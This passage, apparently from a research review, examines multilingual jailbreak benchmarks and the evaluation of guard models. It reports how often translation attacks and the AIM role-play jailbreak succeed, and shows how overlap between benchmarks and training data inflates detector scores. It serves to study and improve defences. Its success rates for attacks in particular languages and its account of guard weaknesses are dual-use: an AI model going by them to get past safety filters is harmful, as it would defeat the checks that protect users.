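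Llama-2 is a less extreme case. Its average unsafe rate outside English was 2.82%, but 22.47% of its responses were invalid, and Deng and colleagues could not tell how much of the low rate reflected real safety. Later studies have the same difficulty. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) attributes some small models' low attack success rates in Swahili to their inability to write coherent text in the language. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that also accept images, found lower attack success in several low-resource languages without any increase in refusals, a pattern it calls "robustness-by-failure".

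One remedy is to count invalid responses as failures, as *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* does. Under that rule, Llama-2's average would rise from 2.82% to about 25%. This stops a model from benefiting from incoherence, but it also counts useless answers the same as dangerous ones. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* counts only unsafe responses, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable even though they use the same prompts. Reporting all three rates, as the original paper did, avoids the problem.

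### The Self-Defence method

One of the open models in the 2023 tests, SeaLLM-v2, had safety training in some Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rates were 2.86% in Vietnamese, 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese, compared with 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili. Safety training in a language therefore seems to help, but collecting the data by hand is expensive. Deng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called Self-Defence, in which the model produces its own training data:

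1. The developer supplies a few English seed examples, some of them harmful requests with suitable responses and others ordinary requests with helpful answers.
2. The model writes more examples of both sorts.
3. The model translates them into the target languages.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the combined set.

The fine-tuning data for ChatGPT consisted of 50 English pairs, 15 harmful and 35 ordinary, plus their translations into MultiJail's nine other languages, for a total of 500 pairs. Fine-tuning reduced the average unsafe rate from 10.19% to 3.95% on plain prompts, and from 80.92% to 60.00% on prompts combined with the AIM jailbreak prompt.

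Deng and colleagues don't state where the seed examples came from, so we can't tell whether they were related to the test prompts. Training and testing use the same languages, so the result doesn't show whether the method protects other languages. The instructions for generating harmful training examples also mention users who try to make the model role-play as an unrestricted assistant, and AIM is an attack of this kind. These two similarities make the test easier, though they don't amount to copying it.

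A further experiment casts doubt on how much the harmful examples helped against AIM. Deng and colleagues varied their share of the training data and measured safe responses on a sample of the prompts, along with accuracy on two general multilingual tests:

| Harmful share of training data | Safe, plain prompts | Safe, with AIM | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33% | 37.00% | 46.67% |
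| 30% | 93.00% | 34.00% | 41.39% |
| 70% | 95.33% | 69.00% | 40.83% |
| 100% | 97.67% | 83.67% | 35.28% |

With AIM, the main experiment's mixture, which had 30% harmful examples, did no better than data with none. The original ChatGPT had given safe responses to only 17.60% of the full set. The description implies that the 0% model was fine-tuned on ordinary pairs alone. If so, most of the improvement against AIM came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the harmful examples. Larger shares of harmful examples improved safety, but general accuracy fell.

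### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the plain MultiJail prompts on several newer open models. They used a different judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, and warn that their figures are not comparable with published MultiJail results. But they applied the same judge to translated variants of prompts from another benchmark, HarmBench, so the two sets can be compared. The last column below averages their HarmBench results over the eight non-English languages that both sets include.

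| Model | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, nine other languages | HarmBench variants, eight shared languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 1.3% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Olmo-3 | 0.6% | 7.2% | 25.6% |

All three models failed roughly four or five times as often on the HarmBench variants as on MultiJail, and the choice of languages can't explain the difference. MultiJail's requests may be milder. Its prompts may also overlap with the models' training data, since they and their sources had been public for years. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

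A fourth model, Qwen3.5, had an attack success rate of zero in English and 0.9% in other languages, so MultiJail has little room left to measure improvement in it. Olmo-3 still has a large gap between English and other languages, but its attack success rate doesn't rise steadily from high-resource to low-resource languages. The rate was 6.8% in high-resource languages, 8.9% in medium-resource ones and 6.0% in low-resource ones.

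In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) machine-translated the English prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They kept the 47 prompts with the best translations and tested them on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts, with 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. The prompt set is so small that 13.0% is only about six answers.

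Marx and Dunaiski's results show that plain translation rarely worked on most of the models they tested, but they don't show a steep decline since 2023. The paper concludes that translation alone has become much less effective since then, when ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 83.49%. But that rate was measured with AIM, and Marx and Dunaiski tested prompts without it. ChatGPT's 2023 rate in Swahili without AIM was 7.94%, which is lower than DeepSeek's.

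### Guard models

Wang and colleagues tested guard models and other defences on only the 315 Bengali prompts in MultiJail. Llama-3-8B, with no guard, gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the prompts. Llama Guard let through 95.2% of the prompts and Prompt Guard let through all of them. The attack success rate stayed at 4.4% with either guard, so the low rate came entirely from Llama-3-8B. The judge was also strict, counting an attack as successful only if the response received the highest of five harmfulness scores.

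GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before classifying it, let 34.9% through. Its detection rate was far better, but it reduced the attack success rate only to 2.9%, a difference of about five prompts. Results in Bengali alone are weak evidence of how any of these guards would perform in Italian or Korean.

*SEALGuard* (2025) tested guards on a similar set of prompts, mostly in Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard's 8B version detected 58.8% of plain harmful prompts in English and 41.0% of multilingual jailbreak prompts. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation tool fell further, from 59.7% to 21.9%. The multilingual prompts also included jailbreak attacks, so it's unclear how much of either drop was due to language.

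The broadest recent comparison comes from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, who tested 11 existing guards and two of their own on MultiJail and five other multilingual datasets. They also built a new benchmark, BabelSafe, from AI regulations in 13 language settings. Its "refined" prompts hide a rule violation in what looks like a professional or bureaucratic enquiry. These are some of the F1 scores:

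| Guard model | MultiJail | BabelSafe, refined prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Nemotron-8B | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Nemotron-8B shares first place on MultiJail but misses most of BabelSafe's refined prompts. Part of the gap arises because some BabelSafe rules concern legal duties that ordinary guard models aren't expected to enforce. The two models that do well on both sets, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and BabelGuard-7B, received the relevant rule with each BabelSafe prompt. BabelGuard-7B was also trained on data built from the same rules and templates as the BabelSafe test. Its MultiJail score is more independent of that training, particularly because BabelSafe's training data covers only five of MultiJail's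 ten languages.

*CREST* (2025) reports an even higher F1 score on MultiJail, about 0.93 for both versions of its guard model. But F1 behaves oddly on a set with no harmless prompts. A guard can't raise a false alarm there, so its precision is always 1, and F1 depends only on the detection rate *R*:

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*).

If a tester uses only MultiJail's own prompts, an F1 score of 0.93 means a detection rate of about 87%, and 0.85 means about 74%. A guard that blocked every message would get an F1 score of 1.

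## How benchmark prompts end up in training data

Both benchmarks reuse prompts from older collections. Developers train defences on the same collections, so they can end up training on a benchmark's prompts without downloading the benchmark.

### The ancestry of the two benchmarks

| Benchmark | Source of the prompts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 55% |
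| JailbreakBench | Trojan Detection Challenge and HarmBench | 27 | 27% |
| JailbreakBench | AdvBench | 18 | 18% |
| MultiJail | Anthropic's red-team dialogues | 300 | 95% |
| MultiJail | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | 15 | 5% |

AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful instructions released with the GCG attack. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference, and HarmBench is a later benchmark by some of the same researchers. Chao and colleagues give one combined figure for the Trojan Detection Challenge and HarmBench.

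Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues record people attacking a chatbot to find its weaknesses. Deng and colleagues used the dataset's harmlessness scores and topic tags to pick harmful dialogues, left out general questions and answers, and kept only the first sentence of each dialogue. A search for MultiJail's prompts in this data has to cover the text inside each dialogue, because comparing whole records would miss nearly all of them. MultiJail added nine new translations of English requests that already existed.

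JailbreakBench and MultiJail also share an attack template, AIM. It is the Jailbreak Chat template among JailbreakBench's artifacts and the role-play text in MultiJail's intentional setting. If a defence's training data contains AIM, it includes part of both tests, even if the template is paired with different requests.

Many other benchmarks derive from AdvBench and HarmBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) list StrongREJECT, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench alongside JailbreakBench as key derivatives, and count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their derivatives. A developer who avoids training on JailbreakBench may still train on some of its prompts because they also appear in a related benchmark.

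### Adding the benchmark itself

Some developers put the benchmark straight into the training set. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, combined more than 55 public datasets into a collection called GuardSet. They used it to train GuardAdvisor, a guard model that attaches a warning to a risky prompt instead of blocking it. GuardSet's list of training sources includes:

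- 100 items from JailbreakBench's behaviours, all labelled harmful, which matches the harmful half of the benchmark
- 565 JailbreakBench artifacts
- 520 harmful behaviours credited to the GitHub account "llm-attacks", almost certainly a full copy of AdvBench

These 1,185 items make up only 0.6% of the roughly 200,000 training prompts, but the risk to a test depends on how much of the benchmark is in the training set. Here, it apparently includes all of the harmful behaviours.

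Huang and colleagues did nothing improper by training GuardAdvisor on JailbreakBench artifacts, since the benchmark's creators invited developers to do so and the GuardAdvisor paper does not report a JailbreakBench score. The overlap becomes a problem when somebody else compares GuardAdvisor with other guards on JailbreakBench, perhaps without having read the list of training sources.

The paper's own evaluation may also have a smaller leak. One of its tests consists of 239 HarmBench prompts, and HarmBench is not on the training list. The researchers kept the training and test parts of each dataset separate to prevent leakage, but this doesn't catch prompts that appear in two datasets. In the training set, 27 of the JailbreakBench behaviours come from HarmBench or the Trojan Detection Challenge. Up to 27 of the 239 test prompts, or 11%, could therefore have entered training through JailbreakBench.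 The true number is probably lower, because some of the 27 may appear only in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

### Splitting one dataset

More often, developers train on one part of a dataset and test on another. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on WildGuardTrain and tested it on nine benchmarks, including WildGuardTest. This is the fifth degree of overlap, where the test prompts differ from the training prompts but come from the same source.

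This overlap complicates the comparison between GLiGuard and the six other guards it was tested against. One of the six was WildGuard's own model, and another was PolyGuard, whose training data also derives from WildGuard's. At least three of the seven guards were therefore trained on data similar to WildGuardTest, so the other eight benchmarks are better evidence of how GLiGuard compares with the rest.

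A dataset can also influence a defence after training, when it is used to choose among the trained models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its safety training data from HarmBench, keeping the cases where a model refused the plain request but answered a jailbroken version. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples. It then used HarmBench again, along with a test of over-refusal, to choose among the trained models. Even if the two steps used different prompts, this procedure favours models that do well on HarmBench. JailbreakBench would not be a fully independent test of the chosen model, since 27 of its behaviours come from HarmBench or HarmBench's predecessor.

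### Shared ancestors

The borrowed behaviours are most confusing when a paper trains on an older dataset and presents JailbreakBench as new. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity so that it treats a jailbreak like the plain harmful requests it already refuses. They trained the defence on GCG jailbreaks of AdvBench instructions, and on plain harmful instructions from the Trojan Detection Challenge and MaliciousInstruct.

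Wu and colleagues first tested SafeInt on 50 AdvBench instructions that did not overlap with the GCG training set. They then tested it on 50 random behaviours from JailbreakBench, which they call out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ in kind from the training data. But a random 50 should contain about nine behaviours from AdvBench and 13 or 14 from the Trojan Detection Challenge and HarmBench, so nearly half of the second test shares a source with the training data. SafeInt may not have seen those exact prompts, because it may have trained on other parts of the same datasets. The rest, which Chao and colleagues wrote themselves, would make a cleaner test. JailbreakBench records the source of every behaviour, so anyone could report results for the two groups separately.

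Other researchers test on data further removed from their training sources. *INSEP* (2026), which presents a defence against people who strip the refusals out of an open model, takes 1,627 harmful prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench. It expands these to 5,056 by paraphrasing them and by translating them into another language and back. The enlarged set could contain any of JailbreakBench's borrowed behaviours in several wordings. *INSEP* tests on a different dataset, CatQA, and uses an automatic check to make sure it shares no prompts with the training data.

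A check for identical prompts can miss requests with related aims, as *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) acknowledges. Before testing on HarmBench, the researchers compared it with the 250 AdvBench requests they had used for training. They found no duplicates, even after normalising the text, but did find requests with related aims. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the two datasets are completely independent in meaning, which seems appropriate.

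The amount of overlap is hard to guess from a dataset's reputation. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared the sources of one safety training corpus with three sets of harmful test prompts:

| Test set | Test prompts | Also in the training sources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 2 | 0.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe half | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 196 | 19.6% |

AdvBench, one of the best-known collections of harmful prompts, barely appeared in this corpus. Of the 196 BeaverTails prompts, 185 were exact matches that an ordinary text search would have found. The researchers excluded all 196 from their reported results.

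### Near copies inside AdvBench

A random split works badly with AdvBench because many of its instructions are nearly the same. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of prompts. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts had at least one near-duplicate. More than 11% had an almost exact copy, with a similarity of 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no match.

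For comparison, just over 6% of the problems in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a partner at 0.85. HarmBench prompts were much less likely to have a partner than AdvBench prompts. At 0.85, 16% of them had one, which is still more than the 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

Suppose a collection about cakes contains "Give me a recipe for lemon cake" and "Write a recipe for a lemon cake". A random split can easily send one to the training set and the other to the test. If a share *f* of the collection goes to training, and a test prompt has *k* near copies, the chance that at least one of them lands in training is roughly

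1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a random 80% of the data goes to training, a test prompt with one near copy has an 80% chance of having that copy in the training set, and a prompt with two near copies has a 96% chance of having at least one there. An 80/20 split of AdvBench leaves 104 test prompts. At the 0.95 similarity threshold, about 47 of them have a near copy somewhere in the collection, and at least 37 should have one in the training set. At 0.85, the latter number rises to at least 74. Removing only exact duplicates would leave most of these pairs in place.

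The higher threshold is safer to rely on because AdvBench's prompts are all short commands to do something harmful, so a similarity measure may rate two different requests as alike. Golchin and Wetter also note that there is no generally accepted cut-off. Even so, the 37 compromised prompts make up more than a third of the 104 in the test.

The remedy is to group near copies first, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set, much as Neuwinger and colleagues did with their paraphrases and translations.

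Near copies also make it harder to clean a training set for use with JailbreakBench. A developer could delete the 18 behaviours that JailbreakBench borrowed from AdvBench and train on the remaining 502 prompts. If those 18 are typical of AdvBench, about eight would still have a near-identical prompt in the training data, or about 16 at the looser threshold.

### Red-teaming tools and jailbreak classifiers

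Attack prompts spread much as behaviours do. Companies often test their systems with red-teaming tools, programs that send a stock of known attacks and record which ones get through. The thesis *Contamination Effects* compared the prompts in several such tools, including Garak, PyRIT and Giskard, with the training data of jailbreak classifiers from ProtectAI, Katanemo, TestSavantAI and others. On average, more than 65% of the tools' prompts were also in the classifiers' training data, according to the dataset card for *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, two sets of prompts built for the thesis.

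The card doesn't state the rule for deciding when two prompts match, so the 65% figure is hard to interpret. If only exact matches counted, the figure is a minimum, because altered copies would have been missed. A looser rule might have matched prompts that use the same popular template for different requests. The average could also hide large differences between classifiers.

The card also doesn't report how much the overlap changed any score, only that it can inflate scores significantly. A result in *GuardNet* (2026) suggests the effect may be large. A ProtectAI classifier had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's behaviours. However, these behaviours are plain requests, which a detector of attacks may not be built to flag.

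The thesis's two replacement datasets exclude prompts found in the training data of widely used classifiers. Their prompts come from public datasets, a Reddit forum, GitHub and published articles. The two datasets are now also public, so developers of future classifiers may train on them.

Outsiders can rarely repeat a comparison like this. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The developers of only two detectors had published enough about their training data for an audit; the others had at most named their sources. For one of the two, PIGuard, the researchers searched the training set for the first 80 characters of every attack in the BIPIA benchmark, ignoring differences in case and spacing. This search finds only verbatim copies, so it too gives a minimum for the overlap.

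Even a complete list of a guard model's labelled examples would not include the text its base model was pre-trained on. *Gate AI* (2026) argues that well-known prompt-injection datasets are "almost certainly" in the pre-training data of every detector built on a modern language model. This is an inference from how widely the datasets circulate online. JailbreakBench and MultiJail are also public, so the same argument applies to them.

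### A case in full: Reflex-Guard and MultiJail

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model that can screen a prompt in about 40 milliseconds. An English-language model called BGE-small turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to classify the prompt as harmful or not.

The training set contains 13,000 harmful prompts from what the paper calls the Anthropic Red Team dataset, and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval. The harmful half of the test set contains 968 prompts from JailbreakHub, 800 made from JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, and 800 made by paraphrasing MultiJail's 315 Bengali prompts. Ahmed and colleagues state that the training set contains nothing from these three datasets, and they describe the test as covering unseen attack sources.

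The classifiers may never have seen MultiJail's Bengali file, but 300 of its 315 prompts are translations of sentences from Anthropic's red-team dialogues, apparently the same collection that supplied the harmful training data. This is not quite certain, because Ahmed and colleagues cite Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper for their data, while Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's red-teaming paper.

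If the collections are the same, we can estimate how many of the English originals were in training. The 13,000 training prompts came from a pool of 160,583, or 8.1% of it. Had the selection been random, each original would have had an 8.1% chance of being chosen, so the expected number is

300 × 13,000 / 160,583 ≈ 24.

By chance alone, the figure would usually fall between 15 and 34. Paraphrasing turned 315 Bengali prompts into 800, so 24 original prompts correspond to about 62 test items.

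But the paper calls the selection "strategic undersampling" rather than random, and explains only that it preserved categories of harm such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. Deng and colleagues had also looked for clearly harmful dialogues. If both teams preferred the same sort of prompt, the overlap would be larger. The table shows how much larger under some hypothetical selection rules, assuming that all 300 originals were in the part of the pool that the training prompts came from.

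| How the 13,000 prompts were chosen | English originals in training | Bengali test items affected |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 24 | 62 |
| At random from the most harmful half | 49 | 123 |
| At random from the most harmful quarter | 97 | 247 |
| So as to include every original | 300 | 762 |

The number could also be zero if the selection excluded the dialogues that Deng and colleagues used. These figures count only the originals. A dialogue contains several messages, and if the pool lists them separately, the training set may include a later message from the same conversation. With four messages per dialogue and random selection, about 86 of the 300 dialogues would have at least one message in the training set.

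It is less clear that any of this helped Reflex-Guard. BGE-small is an English model, so it may not place a Bengali prompt near its English original. A good result could also have another explanation. The harmless prompts described in the paper seem to be in English, so a classifier could learn to treat Bengali script itself as a sign of harm and flag all 800 items without recognising a single request. The paper gives no separate score for Bengali, so it is unknown whether Reflex-Guard did well on these prompts.

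There is also some doubt about which prompts the published scores describe. The best classifier's recall, its detection rate on the harmful prompts, was 95.9%. In the test set as described, 2,568 of the 4,568 prompts are harmful, or 56%. The harmful share can also be calculated from the scores, because every error is either a missed harmful prompt or a false alarm. If *A* is the accuracy (the share of all prompts classified correctly), *P* the precision and *R* the recall, the harmful share is

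(1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

One of the seven classifiers had an accuracy of 0.912, a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.860, which together imply that 50.9% of the prompts it was scored on were harmful. The scores of the other six also imply about 51%. This matches the whole dataset of 30,568 prompts, of which 50.9% are harmful, but not the test set.

This might be a reporting error. It is also what one would expect if the scores came from a random split of all the data, and the paper does mention a split "stratified" by label, which keeps the proportion of harmful prompts equal in the training and test sets. The overlap would then be far worse than any shared source could cause. Each Bengali prompt exists in two or three versions, and 85% of the data would be in training, so about 93% of the Bengali test items would have another version in the training set.

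Lists of the 13,000 harmful training prompts and the prompts behind each reported score would be enough to answer most of these questions. MultiJail's English originals are public, so anyone with the list of training prompts could search it for all 300 sentences. Ahmed and colleagues say that their repository contains the training scripts and that they set every random seed to 42. If the scripts include the rule for choosing the prompts, readers may be able to rebuild both lists without asking for them.

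## How overlap raises a defence's score

Suppose a guard model met a share *f* of a benchmark's harmful prompts during training. Let *s* be its detection rate on those prompts and *n* its detection rate on the new ones. Its detection rate on the whole benchmark is then

*D* = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *n*.

The thesis on red-teaming tools found an average overlap of *f* = 0.65. For example, if a guard catches 98% of the prompts it has seen and 70% of new ones, it scores 0.65 × 98% + 0.35 × 70% = 88.2% at that overlap. A reader would conclude that it misses 11.8% of harmful prompts, but it misses 30% of new ones.

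The score exceeds the rate on new prompts by *f* × (*s* − *n*), which is 18.2 points in this example. The table gives the scores of three guards that each catch 98% of the prompts they have seen.

| Share of test prompts seen | Guard that catches 90% of new prompts | Guard that catches 70% | Guard that catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.8% | 72.8% | 45.8% |
| 30% | 92.4% | 78.4% | 57.4% |
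| 65% | 95.2% | 88.2% | 77.7% |
| 95% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 95.1% |

At 95% overlap, the three scores are within 2.5 points of each other, although the weakest guard misses six times as many new prompts as the best. Overlap can also reverse a ranking. The guard that scores 88.2% would outscore one that had seen none of the prompts and caught 85% of them, but it would be the worse choice against a new attack.

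The false positive rate follows the same formula, with *f* as the share of harmless test prompts that also appear in the training data. This overlap makes the rate look too low.

Real overlaps vary widely. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, checks the classifier's training data against six public benchmarks before reporting any scores. It finds 899 of the 900 test prompts from the PL-Guard benchmark and 765 of the 900 from its adversarial version, and drops PL-Guard altogether. For another benchmark, it removes the 149 matching rows and reports results on the other 851. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guard against jailbreaks and prompt injection, reports that 21.3% of the test prompts in the Aegis-2.0 dataset and 27.1% of those in a Russian prompt-injection set overlap with its training data.

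Even without knowing *s*, a reader can put a floor under the rate on new prompts. Since *s* cannot exceed 1,

*n* ≥ (*D* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If a guard has a detection rate of 90% and the overlap is 21.3%, it must catch at least 87% of new prompts, so the score is still informative. With an overlap of 85%, as in the adversarial version of PL-Guard, that minimum drops to 33%. Once the overlap reaches 90%, the guard could get the same score without catching any new prompts.

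The accuracy of these figures depends on the estimate of *f*. This estimate should count only harmful prompts, but published audits usually count all test prompts. The estimate also depends on the matching rule. An early rule in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which compared four-character sequences, removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training rows, so the developers replaced it. Of the 1,964 prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test set, only 176 (9%) matched real content word for word.

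There is also a hidden assumption in calling 30% the true miss rate. It supposes that the seen prompts would have been as hard as the new ones if the guard had never met them. Let *u* be the rate at which the guard would then have caught them. The difference between the two measured rates has two parts:

*s* − *n* = (*s* − *u*) + (*u* − *n*).

Overlap accounts for *s* − *u*. The rest, *u* − *n*, comes from a difference in difficulty and would exist even without overlap. A researcher who compares old prompts with new ones measures only the sum, *s* − *n*.

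### Recalling prompts and recognising datasets

Overlap may raise a guard's score because the guard recalls particular prompts or near copies of them. The guard may also, as in the cake example, learn patterns in a dataset and use them to guess the label of any prompt from that source. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes direct leaks from "distributional" contamination, where "the item is new, but the template is not". Deleting every copied prompt from the training data prevents recall, but the guard can still learn the dataset's patterns from the prompts that remain.

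A detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) seems to have relied on such habits. With the same settings, its accuracy was 100.0% on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types withheld from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. This overlap can explain at most part of the perfect score, because the detector also classified the other 29.9% correctly. Those prompts came from the same templates and attack types as the training data. Familiarity with these shared sources explains the result better than memorisation of individual prompts, though the withheld types may also be harder to detect.

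To separate the two effects, a tester can split the same data in three ways, as *Gate AI* does with 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks:

1. A random split lets the detector use both recall and familiarity with the source.
2. A grouped split keeps near copies together, so none of them can be in both training and test. The drop from the random split estimates the contribution of recall.
3. Leave-one-dataset-out testing withholds the whole source. Any further drop estimates what familiarity with the source contributes, plus any change in difficulty.

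The grouped split catches only near copies with similar spelling, so a paraphrase of a training example can still end up in the test data. If the data contain no near copies, the grouped split is just another random split, and *Gate AI* rightly warns that comparing the two splits is then uninformative.

Another check in the same paper shuffles the correct labels and scores the detector's existing answers against them. The paper treats a chance-level result as confirmation that individual prompts have not leaked. But the check can't fail, because any set of answers will score at chance level against random labels, whether or not the detector memorised its training data. The check does provide a useful baseline, which is that a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 84.4% on this collection, because about 73% of the prompts are attacks. That baseline makes the detector's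 own scores of around 98.6% on the random split less impressive.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Max Fomin, of the security company Zenity, carried out a large leave-one-dataset-out study in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Let *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on be the datasets, and let *C*₋ᵢ be a classifier trained on all of them except *S*ᵢ. The result for each dataset is

scoreᵢ = metric(*C*₋ᵢ, *S*ᵢ),

where the metric can be accuracy, AUC or anything else that compares the classifier's answers with the correct labels.

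Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include AdvBench, HarmBench, attempts to extract a password, attacks hidden in emails, and ordinary business email. Two of the password datasets were so alike that he merged them for this test, leaving 17. The classifiers are linear probes, which use a weighted sum of a language model's internal activity as it reads a prompt to decide whether the prompt is malicious.

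He compared this procedure with ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled data at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. These are the AUCs for probes on four models:

| Language model | Random five-part split | Leave one dataset out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
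| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

When the Llama probe's AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912, the share of malicious-harmless pairs it ranks the wrong way round rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, or 22 times as many. Using the official test sets that six of the datasets provide did not lower the AUC, which was 0.997. The prompts in those sets were new to the probe, but they came from the same sources as its training data.

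The gap also varied greatly between datasets. On the prompt-injection dataset jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. On SafeGuard, another prompt-injection dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little. Among the datasets of plain harmful requests, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training.

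### How much the dataset gives away

To test whether a probe could recognise the sources, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activity of Llama's last layer, and 96.6% of the time using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

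A classifier can score well on this collection by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from, without learning what an attack looks like. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Based on the published sizes and proportions, a classifier given only the name of each prompt's dataset would be right on about 90% of all samples if it always chose the more common label in that dataset.

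Datasets with only one label account for only part of the gap. In five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts in reasonable proportions, Fomin still found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. Even in a mixed dataset, the malicious prompts may share one style and the harmless ones another.

The study doesn't fully separate recall from recognition, because none of its splits keep near copies on the same side. A random split of AdvBench, for instance, puts many near-identical instructions on both sides. But the Llama probe has only 4,096 weights, far too few to memorise 105,000 individual prompts, so recall probably accounts for a small part of the gap. Fomin also found that exact duplicates across datasets made up 10.5% of the data, and that all of them were harmless prompts.

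Some of the gap probably also comes from a change of task. Some datasets are the only source of a particular kind of attack, so leaving one out removes every example of that attack from training. One such dataset, InjecAgent, hides its attacks in the output of software tools. Without training on InjecAgent, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Cross-validation scores were nearly perfect for both models, so they did not predict this difference.

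Testing on a left-out dataset gives too favourable a result when similar datasets stay in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of plain harmful requests, and training a probe on one helps it detect the other. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. JailbreakBench borrows from both, so leaving it out while training on them would also make the score too high.

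### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. One trained the probe against an adversary that was trained to predict which dataset an example came from. Others gave small datasets more weight, balanced the kinds of attack or the labels, or removed the features most tied to particular datasets. Their effects on left-out datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. These figures seem to be for accuracy, while the main gaps are in AUC, so they are only roughly comparable, but none of the remedies came close to solving the problem.

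Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's activity that best distinguished the datasets. Detection of one set of email attacks rose by 21.4 points, but detection of InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the activity that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify an attack, so removing it can weaken detection.

It is still uncertain how much particular shortcuts contribute. Of the 50 most influential features in one probe, 14 lost much of their weight or changed sign when a dataset was left out. Deleting all 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, since other features could take their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

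He lists other limits of leave-one-dataset-out testing. It uses fixed prompts, so a classifier that passes may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. The result depends on which datasets the tester includes, and if they all came from similar methods, it will overstate how well the classifier works in real use. The test also needs a separate training run for each dataset, which takes minutes for a linear probe but could take a great deal of compute for a large guard model.

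### When the left-out prompts are harder

A classifier can score low on a left-out dataset for reasons other than a failure to generalise. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on ten attack datasets and several harmless ones. They tested it on unused samples from those datasets and on two attack datasets left out of training. It caught 94% of one, MaliciousInstruct, better than its average on the familiar datasets, but only 71% of the other, ToxicChat.

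The small classifier had never seen ToxicChat, but it did better there than the four general-purpose defences Rawat and colleagues also ran, which caught between 15% and 56% of the dataset. Its lower score on ToxicChat therefore probably has more to do with the prompts than with their absence from training. Without the other four results, readers could not distinguish this from a failure on new data.

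### Young's public and new prompts

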